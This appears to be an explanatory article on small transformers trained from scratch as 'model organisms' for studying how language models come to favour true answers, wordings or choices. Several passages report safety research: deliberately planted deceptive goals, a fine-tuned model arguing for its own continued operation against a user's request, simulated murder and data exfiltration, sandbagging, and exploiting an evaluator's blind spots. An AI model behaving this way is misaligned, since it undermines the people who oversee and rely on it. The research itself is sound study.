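# Small transformers trained from scratch as model organisms for how language models form preferences

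## What is a small-model organism, and what does it mean for a language model to prefer something?

A small-model organism is a miniature language model that researchers train from random starting weights, on text they have written, generated or edited themselves, to find out how training produces some behaviour. Most have between about one million and a few hundred million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial chatbot, and some have far fewer. Many train in hours on a single processor, so researchers can change one feature of the training text, train again from scratch and compare the results. Nobody can do this routinely with a commercial system. Researchers use the method to study preferences, such as a model's tendency to favour a correct answer over a false one, or one wording over another. Both terms need some care, because "organism" is borrowed from biology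 and "preference" from the way we talk about people.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

Nearly all these models are decoder-only transformers, the design behind OpenAI's GPT-2 and most of the chatbots that followed it. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position, the transformer uses the current token and the earlier ones to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

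The probability of a whole string follows by multiplication:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "cats" 0.1 after "the", and "sleep" 0.2 after "the cats". The string "the cats sleep" then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the same model gives "sleeps" 0.05 after "the cats", the ungrammatical "the cats sleeps" has probability 0.0025, a quarter as much. When a prompt comes first, the product includes only the tokens after it. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a product of hundreds of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer strings tend to score lower, and researchers have to account for this.

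The adjustable numbers that turn tokens into probabilities are the model's parameters, or weights. Training runs the model over the corpus and changes the parameters in small steps so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The loss for "the cats sleep" is 1.54, and it falls to 1.30 if training raises the probability of "sleep" from 0.2 to 0.4. Over a whole corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If one continuation follows a certain prompt four times in five and another follows it once in five, the best probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The formula has no term for truth, grammar or good conduct. A model that had learned its corpus perfectly would reproduce the corpus's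 proportions, so the network and the way it learns must explain any departure from them, as well as how the model responds to prompts that the corpus never contained.

Small-model organisms vary considerably in size. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models ranging from four layers and 3.5 million parameters to twelve layers and 86 million, with single characters as tokens and a vocabulary of about 57. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, built a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens for models trained on simple stories. A larger vocabulary makes a model larger because every token has its own parameters. Their largest model has 35 million parameters with that vocabulary and 65 million with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The smallest models are in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical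 learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), which trained 100 of them from different random starts, each with one layer and four numbers to represent each token.

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model with random weights learns to predict tokens on a broad corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower set, usually examples of the behaviour someone wants. In *Tiny language models*, Gross, Tzach and colleagues (2025) measured how much pretraining contributes at small scale. They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks and so is not decoder-only, to sort news articles into four topics, using 1,000 examples of each. Without pretraining, it sorted 84.0% correctly. Pretraining on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs raised this to 89.1%, and pretraining on about six million raised it to 93.5%. A fine-tuned model therefore carries over a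 good deal from pretraining. A model trained from scratch has no earlier phase, so everything it has learned comes from one known corpus.

### Mice, fruit flies and transformers

The term "model organism" spread through biology in the 1990s with the genome projects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), and in 2000 the US National Institutes of Health put the mouse, the fruit fly, the roundworm and several others on an official list. Biologists had favoured such species long before the term spread, largely because they breed fast, take little room and cost little to keep. The Wistar Institute standardised its rats in 1906, which reduced variation between animals and made it easier for laboratories to reproduce results.

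Extrapolating from model organisms remains difficult. A drug that cures a mouse may do nothing for a person. Mice and humans descend from a common ancestor and develop along similar pathways, which gives biologists a general reason to hope that results will transfer, but they still have to check the match trait by trait. Strict standardisation can make the match worse, because a very uniform animal represents fewer others.

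AI researchers have borrowed the term twice. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) proposed deliberately giving a model a bad trait, such as behaving well throughout training but pursuing a different goal once in use, so that researchers could study the failure and test remedies on it. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares this to studies that produce a disease in laboratory mice. In *Three types of model organism*, Ward (2026) sorts such models by whether they are meant to stress-test a safety method, show that a failure can arise in realistic training, or be the feared system itself. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning an existing model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) define model organisms that way in *How to train your model organism*, and made several, including one that leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid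 arthritis when the patient is a woman. They also found that this kind of fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities.

Finke and colleagues instead use the term for small models trained from scratch. They credit TinyStories, an earlier set of synthetic children's stories, with having given researchers "small model organisms", and they trained their own models, the smallest with 1.25 million parameters, on two million new stories. Training each one takes at most 12 hours on one graphics processor. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which studies a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare's text, calls such models "practical laboratories". The experimenter chooses the training text and measures which traits the model learns from it, rather than planting a trait and testing whether anyone can detect or remove it, as in Hubinger's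 kind of study. From here on, "model organism" alone means a small transformer trained from scratch.

The term "model organism" has no settled usage. *On Model Organisms* (2026), by a researcher at Arcadia Impact, proposes reserving it for models from training pipelines that real companies use or might use. A model whose training someone has deliberately altered to see what happens would instead be an ablation or a "knockout", after the mice in which geneticists disable a gene. One example is Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930. By this definition, a small transformer trained on an edited corpus is closer to a knockout than to a model organism. The distinction seems fair, though the term is commonly used more loosely.

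Biologists generally expect findings to carry over from one species to another because the species share an ancestor, but a small model and a large one have no common ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for neural networks used as stand-ins for animals. It reports a suggestion by Hardalupas that such networks resemble "Krogh organisms", species that suit one question extremely well but support few generalisations, like the squid whose unusually large nerve fibre made electrical recordings easy. A small transformer is closer to a large one than a network is to an animal, since the two transformers share an architecture and minimise the same loss. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to the white mouse and infers from the shared architecture that well-tested results will transfer easily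 to most large models. That inference is too quick, because the paper also defends its choice of a small model on the ground that a far stronger one might master its test languages, which break the rules of human language, by memorisation alone. If so, the result that is supposed to transfer depends on model size.

### Three senses of "preference"

A model has a *likelihood preference* when it gives one continuation a higher probability than a competing one after the same prompt. The imaginary model above prefers "sleep" to "sleeps" by four to one. Krestnikov looks for likelihood preferences in mathematics. His main corpora contain each problem twice, once with correct working and once with an error. When the errors are random, the 86-million-parameter models give the correct version 59.0% of the total probability they assign to it and all the errors the generator could have produced. The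 baseline is 50%, the score of a model that only reproduces training frequencies (the frequency-matching null). Comparing the correct version with a single error would exaggerate the effect, because the probability of an error is divided among many possible errors (mass splitting).

A *generalisation preference* is a model's tendency to apply one rule rather than another to new cases when both fit the training data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) gives an example, although its model, Qwen3-4B, has four billion parameters and was already pretrained. The researchers fine-tuned it on mathematics questions with every final answer in a box. These examples fit both "box the answers to mathematics questions" and "box every final answer". On other questions, such as requests for gift advice, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers,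 so it had mostly learned the narrower rule. The rate rose to 94.5% when each boxed training answer began with a sentence stating the wider rule, but an irrelevant sentence in its place still raised the rate to 62.5%. The researchers have no explanation for the irrelevant sentence's effect, which is a reason for caution about inferring a model's choice of rule from the meaning of its training text.

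Linguists have long asked the same question about children. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that the speech children hear fits several grammars, yet children settle on the same one. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tests this argument by training GPT-2-style models from scratch. It trains each model three times, each time with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

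A *choice preference* is a stable tendency to pick some outcomes or tasks over others when offered a choice. For example, a researcher might ask a model a hundred times to choose between writing a poem and debugging a program, presenting the tasks in both orders and varying the wording. If the model picks the poem ninety times, it has a choice preference for the poem, but if it picks whichever task comes first, it has no choice preference between the two tasks. A model must be able to process the offer to have a choice preference, which excludes a model trained only on arithmetic. The evidence for coherent choices comes mainly from large models.

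A model's preferences in one of these senses don't determine its preferences in the others. For example, a corpus of short sentences like "the cats sleep" and "the dog sleeps" fits both a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. Two models could have identical likelihood preferences on every sentence of that corpus but continue "the cats near the dog" differently, one with "sleep" and the other with "sleeps". Likelihood preferences can also be mistaken for preferences between outcomes. If a model answers every question about options A and B with "A" 60% of the time because that letter is more common in its corpus, its likelihood preference is for the letter. It will seem to prefer poems when the poem is option A, and debugging when the options are swapped. Similarly, the model that boxed its answers was never offered boxes as an outcome to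 choose, so its habit doesn't show what it would pick if it were.

### Raters' preferences, and wanting

In work on chatbots, "preference" can also mean the preference of a human rater. People compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the kind of answer they chose more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Wang and colleagues describe it, learns from pairs of a chosen and a rejected response and raises the relative likelihood of the chosen one. Training may turn the raters' preference into a likelihood preference of the model, but the two need not agree, and a test proposed by Hubinger and colleagues shows how they could differ. They suggest training a model for high scores while its prompt describes an evaluator who likes short answers and knows no Spanish, then asking it to translate something into Spanish. The evaluator presumably wants a short, correct translation,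 but the model may produce a short, incorrect one because the evaluator cannot tell the difference.

Preference data sometimes reflect nobody's preferences. When Wang and colleagues used DPO to install clinical biases, they labeled a response "chosen" because they wanted training to make it more likely, not because they thought it was better medicine.

The definitions above mention only probabilities and behaviour, so they don't imply that a model wants or feels anything. Much simpler systems, which it would be odd to describe as wanting something, also satisfy the first definition. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* trained 5-gram models as well as transformers. A 5-gram model is essentially a smoothed table of how often each word follows the four before it. Trained on enough English, it gives "the cats sleep" a higher probability than "the cats sleeps", and so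 has a likelihood preference.

The same caution applies to behaviour that sounds like wanting, though this is a harder case. De la Fuente and Conmy also fine-tuned a model on answers that defend its own continued operation. In one test, it played a university help desk during an account migration and kept recommending that it stay available, even after the user had repeatedly asked for only a short incident note. The model learned this behaviour from training answers that another model, GPT-4.1, had written to include it, so explaining it doesn't require a desire to go on existing. One reader who replied to Hubinger and colleagues said it is "extremely tricky" to measure how much an AI system "wants" to do something, as opposed to doing it because it has to. Comparing two probabilities cannot show whether any such system has wants.

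## Why train a small model from scratch instead of studying a large one?

Suppose a commercial chatbot gives "Canberra" a higher probability than "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The correct answer may be more common in its training text or appear in better-written documents, or the probability of a wrong answer may be split among several cities. Krestnikov cites earlier studies that support the first two explanations. Large models recall a fact more reliably when more documents contain it, and when documents conflict, their answers tend to match the more formal ones. On the web these features usually occur together, and nobody outside the company can search the chatbot's training text to separate them. A researcher who trains a small model can write one corpus in which both answers are equally common and equally well presented, then a second that changes only frequency or only presentation.

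### What the experimenter controls

The main advantage of training from scratch is that researchers can change the pretraining corpus. They can delete one kind of sentence, swap two names or double the share of one source, then train again from random weights, so the new model has never seen the original version. Fine-tuning cannot do this because a pretrained model keeps much of what it learned from its first corpus.

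The experimenter also knows every string the model has seen, and so can confirm that something was absent from training. A program generates Krestnikov's contradictory mathematics corpora from a seed and can rebuild them byte for byte. Krestnikov publishes a checksum for each corpus, a short code that changes if any character does, so other researchers can confirm that they have the same text. A script also checks that each problem's error in the corpus is on the list of errors used in scoring, and stops if one is missing.

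Small models take little enough compute that researchers can train them repeatedly with different seeds, which matters because the seed alone can change the results. As a check on the scoring, Krestnikov trained two models of 3.5 million parameters on correct solutions only. The correct answer should have received nearly all the probability, but it received 59.7% with one seed and 68.5% with the other. A researcher who trained only one model on each of two corpora could easily mistake a nine-point gap like this for an effect of the corpus.

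Researchers can also save many checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters made during training. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 86 million parameters takes up about 340 megabytes, so a hundred checkpoints fit on an ordinary disk. Researchers can use them to find out when a preference appeared and to take measurements that nobody had thought of during training. Krestnikov lost the original logs for one condition but recovered the result in August 2026 by retesting the surviving checkpoints. In another experiment, Krestnikov deleted the weights after evaluation and kept only ratios of probabilities. Those ratios are not enough to tell whether a low score for the correct answer came from a shift towards the false one or from general uncertainty about the arithmetic.

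Finally, the experimenter can match two conditions on everything except one factor, although this takes care. In the experiment with the deleted weights, two corpora were supposed to differ only in how the program picked the false answer. Picking it at random used up numbers from the same random sequence that generated the problems, so the two models trained on different problems. Krestnikov suggests choosing the problems first and drawing the errors from a separate sequence. This mismatch is small compared with those between two commercial models, which may differ in data, size, tokenizer and later training all at once.

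### TinyStories and SimpleStories

Small models would be of little use here if they couldn't write coherent text, and for a long time they barely could. Models with around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely wrote more than a few coherent words, even after extensive training. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained small models on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote consistent stories several paragraphs long with almost perfect grammar, and so did models with a single transformer layer. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade the stories as a teacher would grade a pupil's. The earlier failures had therefore depended on the breadth of the training text as well as the size of the model.

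TinyStories had weaknesses as experimental material. Finke and colleagues found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of its stories. The stories also had no labels, which made it hard to select those on a particular subject, and the code that generated them was not public. For SimpleStories, Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini begin each story with a specified part of speech and initial letter, and follow a given topic, theme, style and narrative feature. They also generated an equally large set in Japanese. The most common four-word phrase in the English set, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories. They published the generation and training code so that others can produce their own variations.

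The labels should help with editing the corpus by subject, for example by removing stories about betrayal, a concept the researchers deliberately included. Another model, given a story and the list of possible labels, picked the right topic 49% of the time and the right style 14.5% of the time. Both figures beat guessing, and Finke and colleagues treat them as lower bounds on label quality. Still, the labels are imperfect, so deleting every story labeled with a subject would probably leave some of that subject in the corpus.

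Finke and colleagues also showed that features of a corpus can appear directly in a model's weights. They trained a one-layer model on each set of stories, using a design that lets researchers read from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest such link ran from the start of the text to "once". Between 6 and 10% of the unusually strong links involved stray characters left over from encoding errors in the stories. A researcher who noticed a similar quirk in a large model trained on unknown text might have no way to find its source.

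The new models' scores warrant more caution. A GPT model rated all of them above the best-known TinyStories model on coherence and quality, but they differed from it in tokenizer and architecture as well as in stories. When Finke and colleagues changed only the tokenizer, coherence rose by 26.7 points out of 100, so better stories cannot be the whole explanation.

### What a run costs

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

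Krestnikov trained the 86-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, with 32 sequences of 256 tokens in each step:

$$5{,}000\times 32\times 256 = 40{,}960{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

$$6\times(8.6\times10^{7})\times(4.1\times10^{7})\approx 2.1\times10^{16}\ \text{operations}$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is some 24 billion times as many as the small run used. A processor sustaining a hundred trillion operations a second would take three and a half minutes to complete the small run and about 158,000 years to complete Grok 4's.

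The figure for Grok 4 is an estimate, and newer models may well have used more compute. Developers often disclose too little to calculate training compute directly. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from the language model's benchmark scores. Its figures also cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, so the gap between developing a frontier model and training a small one is wider than the ratio suggests.

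Training small models takes so little computing power that researchers without dedicated funding can run many experiments. Krestnikov, who had no such funding, reports 553 runs: 218 on a personal Apple computer and 335 on rented or borrowed clusters. On one of the cluster processors, an Nvidia H100, 81 runs took about 45 hours, an average of 33 minutes each, and some of those models had more than a billion parameters. If all 553 runs had used the largest model, with 3.08 billion parameters, and the same 41 million tokens, they would have taken about 4 × 10²⁰ operations in total, less than a millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. Memory still limits model size, and Krestnikov could not run a model of 4.39 billion parameters because it did not fit in the processor's memory.

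### How fine-tuning can distort the result

Fine-tuning a finished model also takes little compute and starts from one that can already hold a conversation, so it is the obvious choice for many purposes. But the fine-tuning itself can change the model in ways that a researcher may mistake for features of the trait.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such marks in 33 fine-tuned organisms, built on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some stated false facts as true, some gave bad advice, some played a game about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The researchers fed 10,000 pieces of unrelated text to each model before and after fine-tuning. They compared the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its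 output, and averaged the differences over the first few tokens. When they translated these averages back into words, the words often named the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added the difference to the cat model's activations as it wrote, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about "cozy cat coffee".

An investigating agent built on GPT-5 received this information and could ask the models five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty questions. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few traces or none. A detection tool that works well on narrowly fine-tuned organisms might therefore find nothing in a model that acquired the same preference in ordinary training.

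Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always favouring cake. When they cancelled the internal difference that revealed the fine-tuning in three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in just one unrelated document for every ten on the subject reduced the traces considerably, although one of the three models then learned its false facts less well.

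*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these findings depend on the method used to install a trait. The researchers used seven methods to install each of three harmless traits in two models of about a billion parameters. The traits were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military topics. Six of the methods fine-tuned the finished model on example answers, documents about the trait or DPO pairs, with or without unrelated data. The seventh added the trait during the DPO stage of the model's original training, which is possible only when a developer has published the training data. The researchers adjusted the amount of training until the versions of each trait showed it about equally often.

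They then tried to detect the traits from the models' activations with four tools, and the success rates varied widely. The most readable recipe varied with the trait, the base model and the tool, but organisms with the trait worked into their original training were usually among the hardest to read. The researchers also trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of a model that had the trait. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the trait 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in models that had imitated one of them. Imitators of DPO-trained organisms were the hardest to read, at 5.6%, compared with 10.8% for the organisms with the trait worked into their original training. A researcher who had used only one recipe could have reached very different conclusions about the tool, depending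 on the recipe.

Both of these studies are about reading a trait from a model's internals, so their results matter less to someone who measures only behaviour. But fine-tuning can distort behaviour too. Wang and colleagues examined 80 organisms from an existing collection called Pando, each trained to follow a hidden rule when making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The organisms followed their rules, but their general chat quality fell to 85.7% of the base model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means that a judge cannot tell it from the base model's. One organism, trained to give one-word decisions, wrote nothing when asked for an explanation. Retraining the organisms with DPO repaired much of the damage.

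The three groups disagree about the simplest remedy, mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible without losing the trait. Szablewski and colleagues found that in eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing made the trait clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two and about the same in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, because in all six of their comparisons it made the models' reasoning less like the base model's. For instance, bullet points, which were common in the added data, began to appear in the reasoning. Part of the disagreement may arise because Wang and colleagues' organisms had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing could bring little benefit but could still do harm.

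De la Fuente and Conmy's boxing experiment is perhaps the clearest warning for anyone studying preferences. An irrelevant sentence made Qwen3-4B's habit of boxing answers spread well beyond mathematics, with boxing rates from 21.5% to 62.5% depending on the sentence. In another version, they used the sentence that states the rule but excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so training never directly rewarded the model for producing them. The model still boxed 97.4% of its answers to other questions. It had presumably seen many boxed answers in pretraining, and the fine-tuning may have drawn on habits formed there. Researchers can't check this without the pretraining corpus, but if they trained a model from scratch, they could count the boxed answers in its training data, remove them and repeat the experiment.

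The effect of fine-tuning can depend even on which model rewrites the training answers. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned a model on answers expressing concern for animals, using versions that either GPT-4.1 or the model itself had rewritten from the same first drafts. GPT-4.1's versions instilled the concern more strongly but lowered the model's score more on a test of difficult science questions. The same happened with answers defending the model's own continued operation.

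Results still depend on the recipe when a model is trained from scratch. At a little over 400 million parameters, Krestnikov's GPT-2-style models assigned 51.2% of the probability to the correct answer against random errors, hardly above the 50% baseline, while models of nearly the same size with the newer Qwen3 design assigned it 56.8%. Anyone who had trained only the older design might have concluded that there was no preference. But training from scratch lets the researcher vary every ingredient, including the ones that a fine-tuned model inherits from its developer.

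### What fine-tuned organisms can do that small ones cannot

A good argument for fine-tuning is that many of the behaviours that worry people require a capable model. De la Fuente and Conmy tested their self-preserving model, which has four billion parameters, in 36 simulated situations involving shutdown, replacement or loss of access, with conversations of up to eight turns. They also measured how often a 32-billion-parameter model committed murder or smuggled out information in simulated scenarios. Minder and colleagues studied a collection that includes models trained to give risky financial advice, which then behaved badly on other subjects as well. Nobody could run such tests on a model trained only on children's stories. Krestnikov's models with up to 86 million parameters never generated a correct solution to a multi-step arithmetic problem, although this was one of the four kinds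 of problem in their training. A model at that level could not follow a scenario in which it must choose between its future operation and a user's instructions.

The limit also applies to fine-tuned models of modest size. Szablewski and colleagues think their base models, which have about a billion parameters, are probably too small for sophisticated behaviours such as deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). To study those behaviours, a researcher has to start from a larger model, and either accept not knowing what it was pretrained on or find one of the few with public data.

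For simpler traits, there is a better case for training a small model from scratch. Szablewski and colleagues expect a trait to be harder to detect the earlier in training a model acquires it, but they altered only one late stage of training, so they could not test this. Testing it on a billion-parameter model would require repeating the pretraining. A taste for Italian food is simple enough to put into children's stories, and a model that learns to write such stories takes half a day to train.

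## Do small models prefer the truth when their corpus contradicts itself?

Small models show a modest preference for correct answers when the errors in their corpus are unpredictable, and little or none when the false answers all follow one rule. The most direct evidence comes from Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory mathematics corpora. The experiments began as a test of an idea about compression, which the results only partly supported.

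### The compression hypothesis

A language model can serve as the core of a compression program. If the model gives a token probability *p*, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is 0.5 and three bits when it is 0.125. The training loss is the average number of bits per token, expressed in different units, so a model with a lower loss encodes its corpus in fewer bits.

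The minimum description length principle also counts the bits needed to describe the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines a two-part code in which a sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with that model's help, choosing the model that makes the total shortest. A more complicated model is worth sending only if it saves more bits on the data than its longer description adds.

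Suppose a corpus gives each problem a correct answer and a false one. The correct answers all follow from the rules of algebra, which the code needs to describe only once. If the false answers are random, the code has to specify each one separately. Picking one of eight possible errors takes three bits, so 5,000 problems would take 15,000 bits. But if the false answers all follow a compact rule, the code can describe that rule once as well, and describing the false system takes about as many bits as describing the true one. A learner that favours short codes should therefore prefer the truth to random errors, but not to false answers that follow an equally compact rule.

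Krestnikov writes the total length as

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M)=L(T_1)+L(T_2)+L(\{z_i\})+\sum_i L(a_i\mid T_{z_i})$$

Here *M* is the model, *D* is the corpus, and *L* is a length in bits. *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the true and false systems. The source-assignment term, *L*({*z*ᵢ}), is the number of bits needed to record which system produced each answer, and the final sum is the number needed to encode the answers once the systems are known.

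Krestnikov's first prediction was that a model would assign more probability to correct answers than to random errors. The second was that it would assign about equal probability to correct answers and to answers from an equally common, coherent false rule. The third was that correct answers would regain their advantage if the errors came from several false rules chosen at random, because recording which of ten rules applies to each of 1,000 problems takes about 3,300 bits. The results partly supported the first prediction, supported the second and contradicted the third.

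The formula describes an ideal learner, and real training may not behave like one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available, and for a neural network the result depends on how precisely one writes down the parameters. Since the training loss doesn't favour the truth, any preference for it has to come from what the network learns easily or fails to learn.

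*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for the general idea. It predicted that learners would move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as training data grew, once the better predictions outweighed the extra complexity. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks followed the same path as ideal two-part compressors. However, that benchmark compares simple and complex features, not true and false answers.

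### Random errors and coherent errors

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each with one correct solution and one incorrect one. For example, one problem is to expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x. The correct working gives 6x + 15 − 4x, then 2x + 15. A random error might change the last line to 2x + 11. In the coherent version, every incorrect solution to this type of problem follows the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 6x + 5 − 4x, then 2x + 5.

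Krestnikov scored the models by aggregate share, which compares the correct completion with every possible false one and has a baseline of 50%. In a second corpus, each problem appears in only one version, either correct or incorrect.

| Aggregate share of the correct answer | 3.5M | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, both versions in the corpus | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
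| Random errors, one version in the corpus | 50.2% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Coherent rule, one version in the corpus, equal lengths | 49.3% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 49.7% |

When the errors are random, models with 86 million parameters trained on either corpus favor the correct answer by about nine points over its share of the training text. The preference appears from 12 million parameters on the second corpus, but only at 86 million on the first.

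The very low scores in the first row don't mean that the smallest models prefer errors. Small models are bad at mathematics, so they put some probability on many wrong strings, and this leakage lowers the share. This is why the 3.5-million-parameter models trained only on correct solutions, mentioned earlier, scored so far below 100%. Such models scored 99.7% with 86 million parameters, so leakage can hide a preference in the smallest models but makes little difference in the largest.

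The coherent rule roughly tied with the truth on the first corpus too. The correct answers received 43.5–48.8% of the probability, but the false completions were about half a token shorter on average, which made them slightly more likely. Among completions of equal length, the correct answers received 46.7–49.3%. However, one false rule from a differently constructed experiment lost to the truth at every size, and Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule decide the outcome.

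The 59.0% comes from problems the models had seen in training. On new problems from a larger corpus, GPT-2-style models with 86 million parameters scored only 45.5% against random errors, again with completions of equal length. Scores rose clearly above 50% only at 418 million parameters, where Krestnikov also switched to the newer Qwen3 design. Leakage explains at least part of the low score, but there is still no clear evidence that an 86-million-parameter model prefers the truth on unfamiliar problems.

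The experiment with several false rules is the main evidence against a graded effect of compression. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the correct answer's share in the smallest models fell from 47.9% to 38.7%, although the formula predicted a rise. Leakage probably contributed to the fall, but a separate test that stored more and more constants in the false rule also found no rise at 86 million parameters. Pair accuracy, however, which compares the correct answer with one false answer at a time, rose from 79.1% with two rules to 90.1% with ten. The model became less able to predict which false answer would appear, so it gave each one less probability.

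Krestnikov had also measured compression directly by running the correct and incorrect solutions through gzip, a file-compression program. Across nine conditions, pair accuracy tended to be higher where the incorrect solutions compressed worse than the correct ones. However, four of these conditions used several false rules, which both inflated pair accuracy and made the text harder to compress. When Krestnikov used aggregate share for the conditions with one to ten rules, the relationship reversed, though five data points are too few to establish the reversal. The paper therefore keeps compression as an interpretation but withdraws the earlier claim that preference rises steadily with the length of the false system's description.

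### How often the falsehood appears

Small models usually prefer a coherent falsehood when it is slightly more common than the truth. Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false answer in 52.8% of comparisons when the true and false systems were equally common, 72.2% when 60% of the solutions were false, 85.3% at 70% and 90.4% at 80%. Mass splitting cannot distort these figures, because a coherent rule gives only one false answer to each problem.

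However, these figures measure how often a model favours an answer and give little information about how strongly. A model that gave every false answer 60% of the probability would favour the false answer in 100% of comparisons, so 72.2% probably reflects a noisy model that has roughly learned the frequencies. Similarly, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that base models, which are trained on ordinary text and have not had any chatbot training, may reproduce factual errors from their corpora, while later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

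Random errors also allow a test in which the corpus shows several different incorrect solutions to each problem. With one correct solution and *K* incorrect ones, a model that reproduces frequencies would give the correct answer 1/(*K* + 1) of the probability, which is 50% with one error, 33.3% with two and 20% with four. In models of 86 million parameters, the correct answer received 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. Its share fell as errors were added, but its advantage over the baseline grew from 6.3 to 16.1 percentage points.

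Part of that growth disappears when the completions have equal length, with advantages of 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points. Krestnikov trained just two models for each number of errors and concludes only that the preference doesn't shrink as random errors become more common. Pair accuracy fell from 88.7% to 76.3%, which on its own would have suggested that the preference does shrink.

Models may also favor a false rule less if other parts of the corpus depend on the truth. Krestnikov added tasks that checked the results of the coherent false rule against other areas of mathematics. Pair accuracy then rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter models. This would be an important exception to the tie between truth and coherent falsehood, but Krestnikov didn't measure aggregate share in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects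 a real preference.

### What the models write

A model's probability scores can differ from the answers it writes. Krestnikov had each model solve 500 problems by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, and checked the answers with an algebra program. At 3.5 million parameters, the models trained with random errors solved 31.1% of the problems, and those trained with a coherent false rule solved 20.8%. At 86 million, the figures were 52.8% and 35.5%. The largest gap at that size was in factoring, with 70.4% against 38.3%.

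This gap appears even at model sizes where the aggregate share shows no preference, and greedy decoding can explain why. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each of six errors 10%. The errors are more probable in total, but the correct answer is the most probable single string, so greedy decoding will usually produce it. If one coherent false answer had the whole 60%, greedy decoding would usually produce that answer instead.

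Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same difference in another setting. They invented a world of fictional people, places and relationships, then simulated experts who each knew part of it and made independent mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. When they instead sampled tokens from the model's own probabilities, accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

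The model had learned the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge, and greedy decoding acted as a majority vote. *Transcendence* (2024) had earlier shown the effect with chess models that played better than the people whose games they were trained on. It attributes the improvement to the players' errors cancelling out and doesn't claim that the models gained new reasoning ability. Abreu and colleagues add that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote won't remove.

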